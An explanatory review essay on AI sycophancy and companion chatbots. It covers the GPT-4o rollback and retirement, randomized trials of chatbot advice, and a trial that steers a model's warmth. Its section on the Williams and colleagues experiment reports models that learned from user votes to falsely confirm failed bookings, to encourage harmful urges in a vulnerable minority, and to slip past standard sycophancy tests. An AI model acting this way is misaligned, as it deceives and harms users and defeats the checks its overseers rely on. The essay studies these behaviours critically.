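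Preference training is probably not the whole explanation. Sharma's team found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of it fell during that training while others rose. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that raters' preferences are the cause.

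These experiments also simplify sycophancy. It is easy to score when a user is wrong about a fact, but much harder when someone wants encouragement about a business plan. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers have not tested how people perceive replies labelled sycophantic. Users may see some of those replies as ordinary politeness.

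### Learning which users to manipulate

The April update flattered users so widely that they noticed. Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) how training on users' votes could produce a fault that most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and vote on its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the votes. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking that failed because of a technical error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In another setting, users described urges to take drugs or steal and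 voted for replies that supported those urges, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging them.

Most real people would not vote that way, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while still giving the other 98% sound advice. The majority's votes would have protected the minority if the model had to treat everyone alike, but it could tell the groups apart and so could earn high ratings from both.

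Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model replaced false confirmations with subtler attempts to talk people out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change after training, and when 2% of users were gameable, they showed none.

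The experiment used simulated voters and small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. It shows that this kind of training can teach a model to exploit a minority, but not how often this happens in commercial products. OpenAI did not report whether the April update treated vulnerable users differently. Its A/B test measured aggregate figures, in which harm to 2% of users could easily go unnoticed.

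### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also had admirers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch, it had the old model write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

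The dispute continued in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users had not been able to choose it since August.

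Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count toward two reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, used human coders to classify 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of that period. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

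OpenAI's explanations changed with the circumstances. It wrote that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred the way GPT-4o talked. But as Wu notes, the company also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar view from a researcher who considered users' attachment itself a safety concern because it led them to resist the model's retirement.

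### Whether it was reasonable to want GPT-4o back

The protesters had a good case. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Many had used GPT-4o for months and then tried its replacement, so they knew far more about both models than someone who rates a single reply. If companies should respect informed preferences, they had more reason to respect these than most of the preferences that chatbots are trained on.

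Some users had also lost a tool they relied on for work. One person quoted by Lai called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. People had spent months learning which instructions worked and had arranged their work around the results. Higher scores on mathematics tests do not make up for losing the benefit of that effort. Others said GPT-5 was worse for their purposes, and one commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

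Users may also have had good reason to prefer GPT-4o's warmth. People choose doctors and teachers partly for their manner, and a discouraged person may accept advice from a friendly source that they would ignore from a curt one. OpenAI had written in April that no single default personality could suit everyone and that users should have more control, but four months later it removed their option to use GPT-4o. Even a user with an unhealthy attachment could reasonably object to losing a confidant overnight. Lai recommends archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry a relationship over to a new model.

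Choice itself mattered to the protesters. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also talked about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. Talk of friendship and grief was about equally common in both groups. The sample came from only 381 accounts, but it suggests that the complaint about OpenAI's conduct was not just an expression of grief.

The protest is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the gameable users voted for the replies that harmed them. Some protesters said the model had relieved their depression, which may well be true, but users it had harmed had less reason to post under #keep4o. Even the protesters' months of experience can't establish whether the model was good for users without a comparison. OpenAI could have let a random group of willing users keep GPT-4o and compared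 their mood, friendships and work with those of users who had moved to GPT-5.

So the protesters could be right that OpenAI treated them badly even if GPT-4o was bad for many of them. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold, so the company had to avoid both faults.

### The tests OpenAI added

In April 2025, OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test with users looked good even though the chatbot's behaviour had got worse. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding evaluations of sycophancy to its pre-launch checks. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, improve its automated and A/B tests, and announce small updates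 along with their known limitations.

The rule about testers' impressions addresses the April decision most directly because it would have let the concerns of a few expert testers outweigh the approval of thousands of users. A sycophancy test should catch a model that flatters everybody, but unless it includes conversations with vulnerable users, it may miss a model that flatters only them, as standard tests did in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

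OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it collected feedback. But a user may stay satisfied for years after the chatbot wrongly persuades them that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

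## Trials of AI advice on personal problems

A chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel may leave them less willing to make up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on people discussing their own conflicts, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Other researchers have followed up with people days or weeks after a chatbot advised them, to ask whether they acted on the advice and how they felt.

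### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with people, using three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the person who wrote each post to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about conduct that could harm someone, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

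The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. On the general requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and models about 87%. Models sided with the author of 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

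The models rarely said outright that a user was right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Outside the forum posts, the percentages count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model gave such a reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about a tenth of the full set. In most other cases it gave a neutral reply or helped without commenting on the action. Cheng and colleagues report that models still endorse actions more often than people do when replies are counted in other ways. On the forum posts, any disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user,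 so even a fair judge who sometimes made mistakes would score above zero. Still, the models did no better than a coin toss. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Strangers on Reddit may also be the wrong comparison. Meng (2026) questioned the study's methods in the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In reply, Cheng's team conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. They had chosen people with no stake in the personal disputes because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Nobody knows whether friends would have been more or less agreeable than the strangers.

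### What approval did to people's judgement

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts that the forum had condemned, then read a randomly assigned reply that either defended or blamed them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the model had hidden instructions to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the other half, as the opposite. An earlier version of the paper includes these instructions (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

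Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval. Trust is scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

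| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
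| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. When the AI had disapproved of their actions, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% when it had approved. A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. People trusted the reply more when told a human had written it, but its verdict influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

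People preferred the replies that served them worse, at least in the imagined disputes, where outsiders agreed that the person had behaved badly. A company that chose between the approving and disapproving chatbots by user ratings would repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025. Users would not have warned the company, because they called both chatbots objective equally often.

### Whether stated intentions show harm

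Being less willing to apologise is not always bad. In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business, and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants probably owed an apology, but others may have been blameless, and the disapproving chatbot would have given them bad advice.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. But without a neutral group, the 0.49-point gap in the last column could mean that approval discouraged people from apologising, that disapproval encouraged them to, or both.

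Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people no more inclined to blame the other person, and no less able to see the other side, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that the disapproving replies produced part of the effect in the earlier experiments, but the question remains open because blaming someone else is different from refusing to apologise.

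Cheng and colleagues did not find out whether anyone actually apologised. The letters are better evidence than the ratings, since writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but they were addressed to imaginary people. The experiments show convincingly that a chatbot's verdict changes how people judge a dispute and that people like a favourable verdict. They are much weaker evidence that approving chatbots damage relationships. Testing that would require following up with participants later, and preferably with the people they had quarrelled with.

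### Advice that people followed without benefit

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population. Each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About eight in nine were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

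By then, 75.6% of those who had sought advice reported following it. They showed little of the distrust that people are often thought to have of advice from machines. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

Even in the hobby group, whose members had not come for help, 59.5% reported following advice from the conversation. GPT-4o gives suggestions whatever the subject, and many are easy to carry out. Participants reported their own behavior, so some may have exaggerated to please the researchers. Their stated intentions predicted whether they later reported following the advice. This gives some support to Cheng and colleagues' use of intentions, although both answers came from the same people.

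Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires and scales, including the WHO-5, into one score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people had noticeably worse anxiety or depression than before.

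Talking about a hobby is more pleasant than thinking about one's debts or marriage, so the early gap does not mean that the advice did damage. The later result is more important because people had had time to act by then.

The advice was also safe by professional standards. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors graded examples of good and harmful advice, and the researchers used the graded examples to train a filter that replaced harmful replies before participants saw them. On review, only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, though 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one without the filter. The trial therefore tested a slightly safer chatbot than the public version. It also tested it on a general population, not on people in crisis.

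### Why safe advice might not help

Much advice tells people to do what they would have done anyway. Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for help, and it suggests putting his phone away at ten. He does so and truthfully reports that he followed the advice. If he had already planned to, the advice didn't change what he did.

Other advice changes what people do without solving their problem. A woman who wants a new job may send five applications on a chatbot's suggestion and still be waiting for replies three weeks later. Someone who has an overdue talk with their partner may feel worse for a month before feeling better for years. A questionnaire about mood and health at that stage would not detect the benefit in either case.

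People who followed the advice improved more in well-being than people who ignored it, but the advice probably doesn't explain the difference. The gap at follow-up was 0.11, but it was 0.17 among people who had talked about hobbies, and advice about a hobby is unlikely to do more for someone's life than advice about their marriage. More likely, people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better, or people who want to please the researchers report both.

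Any average benefit the trial missed was probably very small. The plausible range for the later difference runs from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it. If the advice helped only the three quarters who followed it, their average gain over the hobby group could be at most 0.04 / 0.756, or about 0.05. This average could still hide large benefits for a few people.

In the trial, one session of advice did no more for people's general well-being than a chat about their interests. But the comparison has a serious gap, because everyone talked to a chatbot. Both kinds of conversation might have helped a little, or neither. The trial cannot show how either compares with using no chatbot, or with spending an hour with a sensible friend.

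### Personalisation and repeated use

To test whether personal information improves a chatbot's advice, Luettgau and colleagues gave half of their advice groups a model with access to the participant's questionnaire answers and personal details. These participants followed the advice slightly more often than those whose chatbot had no such information (77.7% against 73.6%), and their later well-being was 0.05 higher. They still did no better than the hobby group.

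Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a longer study of personalisation, *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

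With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and more useful. Each rating rose by about 0.15 points a day on average, with little difference between the three groups. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test. On the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, even in the group whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember, so the wording of the model's instructions may have been responsible.

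Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than personalisation, but the evidence on repeated use is weaker. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so the comparison between groups is fair. They had no group that went without a chatbot, and they changed the topic every day, so the steady rise could partly reflect the order of the topics or people getting used to the study and its questions.

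The same weakness affects the most worrying result. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with human advisers had fallen since the start in the groups whose chatbot had no personalisation or used memory, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a form seems too much like a machine to replace a friend. This explanation is reasonable, but it is only a guess.

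### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect on human relationships more directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

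At the end of the trial, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by it. On a seven-point scale, friends and family scored only 0.13 points higher than the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points higher among people who had used the neutral version.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with others. The difference of 0.20 SD is small for an individual but larger than most of the effects of re-ranking social media feeds. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem disappointing. In their statistical analysis, satisfaction was lower where the chatbot came closer to matching the people in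 someone's life. This fits their explanation, but they did not directly vary how close the chatbot came.

Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating. The group without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys that measured it, so the difference may have arisen because the neutral chatbot made people happier with their friends, rather than because the sycophantic one made them less happy. The sycophantic group did not differ from the others in general mood, so the results after three weeks are less concerning on a hedonist view of welfare than on one that counts friendship as a good in itself.

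In a separate experiment from the same research, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it gave the most useful advice.

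That makes the preference easier to defend. Many of these users wanted to feel understood, which is reasonable after a bad day, and did not mistake flattery for good advice. But a developer who records only which chatbot they chose cannot tell whether they wanted comfort or advice, and may train the model to comfort people who wanted advice.

### Advice that experts rank highly

Experts might judge advice better than the people who receive it. In studies presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit. This is compatible with the results from Cheng and colleagues, who also compared models with Reddit replies, because a model can be too quick to take the user's side and still write a clearer, kinder and more thorough answer than a stranger on a forum.

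Top-voted replies are a weak standard of comparison, though. Strangers write them in a few minutes, and others vote for them without knowing whether the advice worked. Someone with a difficult brother might otherwise have asked a cousin who has known them both for thirty years. An expert who reads the exchange also has only one side of the quarrel to go on, as the chatbot did.

Experts also disagree with one another. When Luettgau and colleagues had professionals grade advice for harm, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team had to drop the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples before training its filter. Experts may find it easier to rank two replies than to grade one, but a high rank from a few experts is still only their opinion of the text.

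Even if the experts are right, better advice may barely improve people's lives. In an invented example, 100 people receive advice and 75 follow it, but 45 of those would have done the same thing anyway, so the advice changed what 30 people did. If the better advice solves the problem for 30% of those 30 and the worse advice for 20%, the better advice helps 9 people and the worse advice helps 6. Experts could prefer the better advice every time, and a trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably still miss the difference in outcomes.

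## A four-week trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

Companion chatbots mostly offer warmth and company, so they can't be judged mainly by the quality of their advice. In spring 2025, researchers in Britain tested how a month of that warmth affects people. They made the same chatbot friendlier or more distant by set amounts, and 3,534 adults talked to it in two linked experiments. Ethics reviewers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute approved the work.

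### Turning warmth up and down

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. As it processes a message, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the model's own numbers at one layer in the middle, which changed everything the later layers did:

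steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the direction and strength of the push. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with three, if the original list is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2), the next layer receives (0.4, −0.95, 0.4) when λ = 0.5 and (−0.2, −1.1, 0.7) when λ = −1.

The researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair sounding like a friend and the other like a tool. They then used a method derived from direct preference optimization to find a vector for relationship-seeking, which made the friendly reply more likely when added and the tool-like reply more likely when subtracted. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. At λ = 1 its replies were strongly relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 they were relationship-avoiding.

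The researchers steered the models instead of writing "be warm" in the instructions because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than 0.25.

The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants encountered. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

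### Five to ten minutes every weekday

In the main experiment, 2,028 people, selected to resemble the British population in age, gender and race, signed up to talk to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the experiment.

Each participant was randomly assigned a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants were also randomly split by subject, with half discussing their health, career or relationships and half debating British government policy. A third random split gave half of them a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and the other half one that started afresh each day.

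In a second experiment, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Both groups filled in questionnaires, including the WHO-5, on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contacts and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into two scores. "Emotional health" mainly reflects mood, anxiety and depression, and "social health" reflects loneliness and connections with other people.

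### What changed over the month

The table compares people whose chatbot sought a relationship (λ of 0.5 or 1) with people whose chatbot avoided one (λ of −0.5 or −1). The brackets give the plausible range for each health effect.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference |
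| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points out of 100 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the friendlier versions more engaging but not more useful, much like those who chose the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

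The engagement advantage also shrank, from about 11 points at the start to about 4 at the end. People tired somewhat of the warm versions and grew to like the distant ones. Preference training usually relies on first impressions, which here would have overstated the advantage that remained after a month.

Mood followed the same pattern. The improvement from a warm chatbot shrank by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 for a distant one, so the gap between them narrowed by about 1.5 points over the 20 sessions.

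None of this affected people's health scores, and neither did memory. The subject of conversation had a small effect. After a month, people who had talked about their own lives had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who had debated policy. The early gap that Luettgau and colleagues found between discussing problems and discussing hobbies had closed within three weeks.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised participants' ratings of whether AI systems are actually conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, although most participants still thought they are not. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

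### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. They usually go together, but a smoker can crave each cigarette and enjoy hardly any of them. Parfit's imagined drug, which creates a craving and gives no pleasure, is the extreme case.

In the British trial, the researchers measured liking through daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting with one question on Fridays, when people rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The researchers call this *separation distress*. With the warm chatbots, liking fell from its early high while separation distress increased.

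The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% still did it. They averaged 65.6 for separation distress, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once. But goodbyes were about as common with relationship-avoiding chatbots as with relationship-seeking ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. The behavioural test therefore supports the idea that warmth creates attachment less strongly than the questionnaire does.

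Sadness at losing something is also an imperfect measure of craving. People can be sad when a good evening class ends without being dependent on it. The result is more troubling because sadness rose while enjoyment fell and health did not improve. Still, enjoyment of the warm versions never dropped below that of the cold ones, and people felt better after talking to them, so someone who values only pleasure could reasonably call the month a small success.

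### Why moderate warmth attracts people most

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. When the chatbot was warmer still, at λ = 1, people liked it less and grew less attached to it. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort many people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or claims to have had its own experiences, may put people off in the same way.

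In this trial's *dose-response curve*, a graph of an effect against the size of the dose, attachment peaks near the middle of the warmth range. A company that adjusted warmth to suit its customers would also settle near the middle, even if it didn't intend to encourage attachment. The researchers scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found an average warmth equivalent to a λ of about 0.3, with newer models tending to be warmer.

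Because of the hump, the table's figures, which pool λ = 0.5 with λ = 1, may understate the pull of a moderately warm chatbot. They also compare warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, which few companies would sell, so making an ordinary chatbot warmer may have smaller effects than those in the table.

### The "dependency profile"

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

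| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% |

They then estimated how much relationship-seeking increased the share of people in the dependency group. The *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected, was 23. This means a relationship-seeking chatbot put about 4 more people in every 100 into the group than a relationship-avoiding one did. When they compared a relationship-seeking chatbot that discussed personal matters with a distant one that discussed politics, the number was 11, or about 9 more people in every 100.

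The reported figures fit a rise in the "dependency" profile from roughly 21% with the cold chatbots to 25% with the warm ones. About a fifth of the people who spent a month with a chatbot designed to keep its distance also had this profile, and warmth does not explain those cases.

One reason may be that the classification depends only on the direction of the two trends, not their size, so a person who liked the chatbot slightly less and missed it slightly more counts alongside someone in real distress. It also has no category for people who stayed the same, so random variation in their answers can put them in any of the four. The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is also modest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have put it at the usual 5% threshold.

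The profile establishes that warmth leads more people to want a chatbot they enjoy less. To show dependence, researchers would need to know what happens after the chatbot is gone. Nobody followed the 23% to see whether they looked for another one, or whether they missed this one a week later.

### How much the trial leaves open

Participants were randomly assigned to levels of warmth, topics and memory settings, so comparisons between these are fair. Comparing a month of use with a single session is not fair, because the two experiments recruited from the same pool but did not assign people at random to one or the other. For example, participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but people who agree to a month of daily conversations may be more sociable with machines to begin with.

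The same problem affects the explanation of why personal conversations had worse results than political ones. People who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than people who had only one session, whereas people who discussed their own lives did no better or worse. The researchers infer that personal conversations were a missed chance to improve emotional health but did no direct damage. That may be right, but it depends on comparing two groups that were not randomly assigned.

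The trial estimated fairly precisely how a month with a warm chatbot affected people's health compared with a month with a cool one. The plausible effect on emotional health ranges from a loss of 0.05 SD to a gain of 0.05 SD. For social health, the range is from a loss of 0.02 SD to a gain of 0.10 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile. So the warm chatbot probably did the average person no noticeable harm compared with the cool one. Detecting a smaller effect would take a much larger trial. Like the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, this one had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot.

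The conclusions are also limited because the researchers paid participants £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed, and decided when they talked, for how long and roughly what about. People who install a companion app choose a character they like and open the app when they feel alone, perhaps for hours. They might gain more than paid participants because they need company more. They might also be more easily hurt, and the users whose cases have led to lawsuits are hardly typical of the British public.

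The trial is still evidence about attachment, even though participants were paid to use the chatbots. They had not sought a companion and spent less than an hour a week with one, yet the warm versions left them sadder than the cold ones did when the conversations stopped. Losing a paid routine can't explain the difference, since people with cold chatbots lost the same routine.

### Heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT studies

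Earlier in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. That made nine groups, all of which used a chatbot.

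In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the two voices appeared to leave people less lonely than text did. The revised version, from October, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. A weakness of the March analysis is that it compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the type of chatbot affected how long they used it (4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice). It therefore compared unusually keen users of text with ordinary users of voice, which loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

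The result that drew the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. Press reports such as Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* led with this. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for people who became lonely during the trial, for example after a breakup in the second week.

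The heavy users were also heavy only by the trial's standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. In OpenAI's companion study, which analysed over 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users, emotional conversations made up a large share of use only for a small group of people who used the voice mode heavily. The two studies provide little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a chatbot, because they included so few of them.

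A longer study suggests that chatbot use and loneliness each increase the other. Dunigan Folk and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, according to *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. People who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and people who were lonelier tended to use chatbots more later. Both links were weak and about equally strong. Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence of cause than surveying them once, but something else in their lives could still drive both changes.

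### Telling a companion personal things

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who choose to use AI companions. The respondents were 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their conversations, which totaled more than 460,000 messages.

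The reasons people give for using a chatbot seem to leave out much of what they do with it. Only 11.8% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite character with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of those who shared conversations had at least one that the researchers classed as companionship.

More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, but the opposite held for people who came mainly for companionship. They reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it intimate things. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, a summary from the university where most of the team works, calls the finding on disclosure striking because confiding in people tends to have the opposite effect. The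 researchers suspect this is partly because a chatbot cannot confide in return.

A simpler explanation is that people with painful secrets have more to disclose and are less happy, whoever or whatever they tell. Zhang and colleagues asked about well-being only once, so they cannot tell this apart from harm done by the app, and their data don't support the word "worsen" in the headline. They did find that people with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, which fits the idea that loneliness comes first. But they found no evidence that companionship use weakened the link between having few close contacts and having low well-being, which it should do if a chatbot can stand in for friends.

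### Taking the chatbot away

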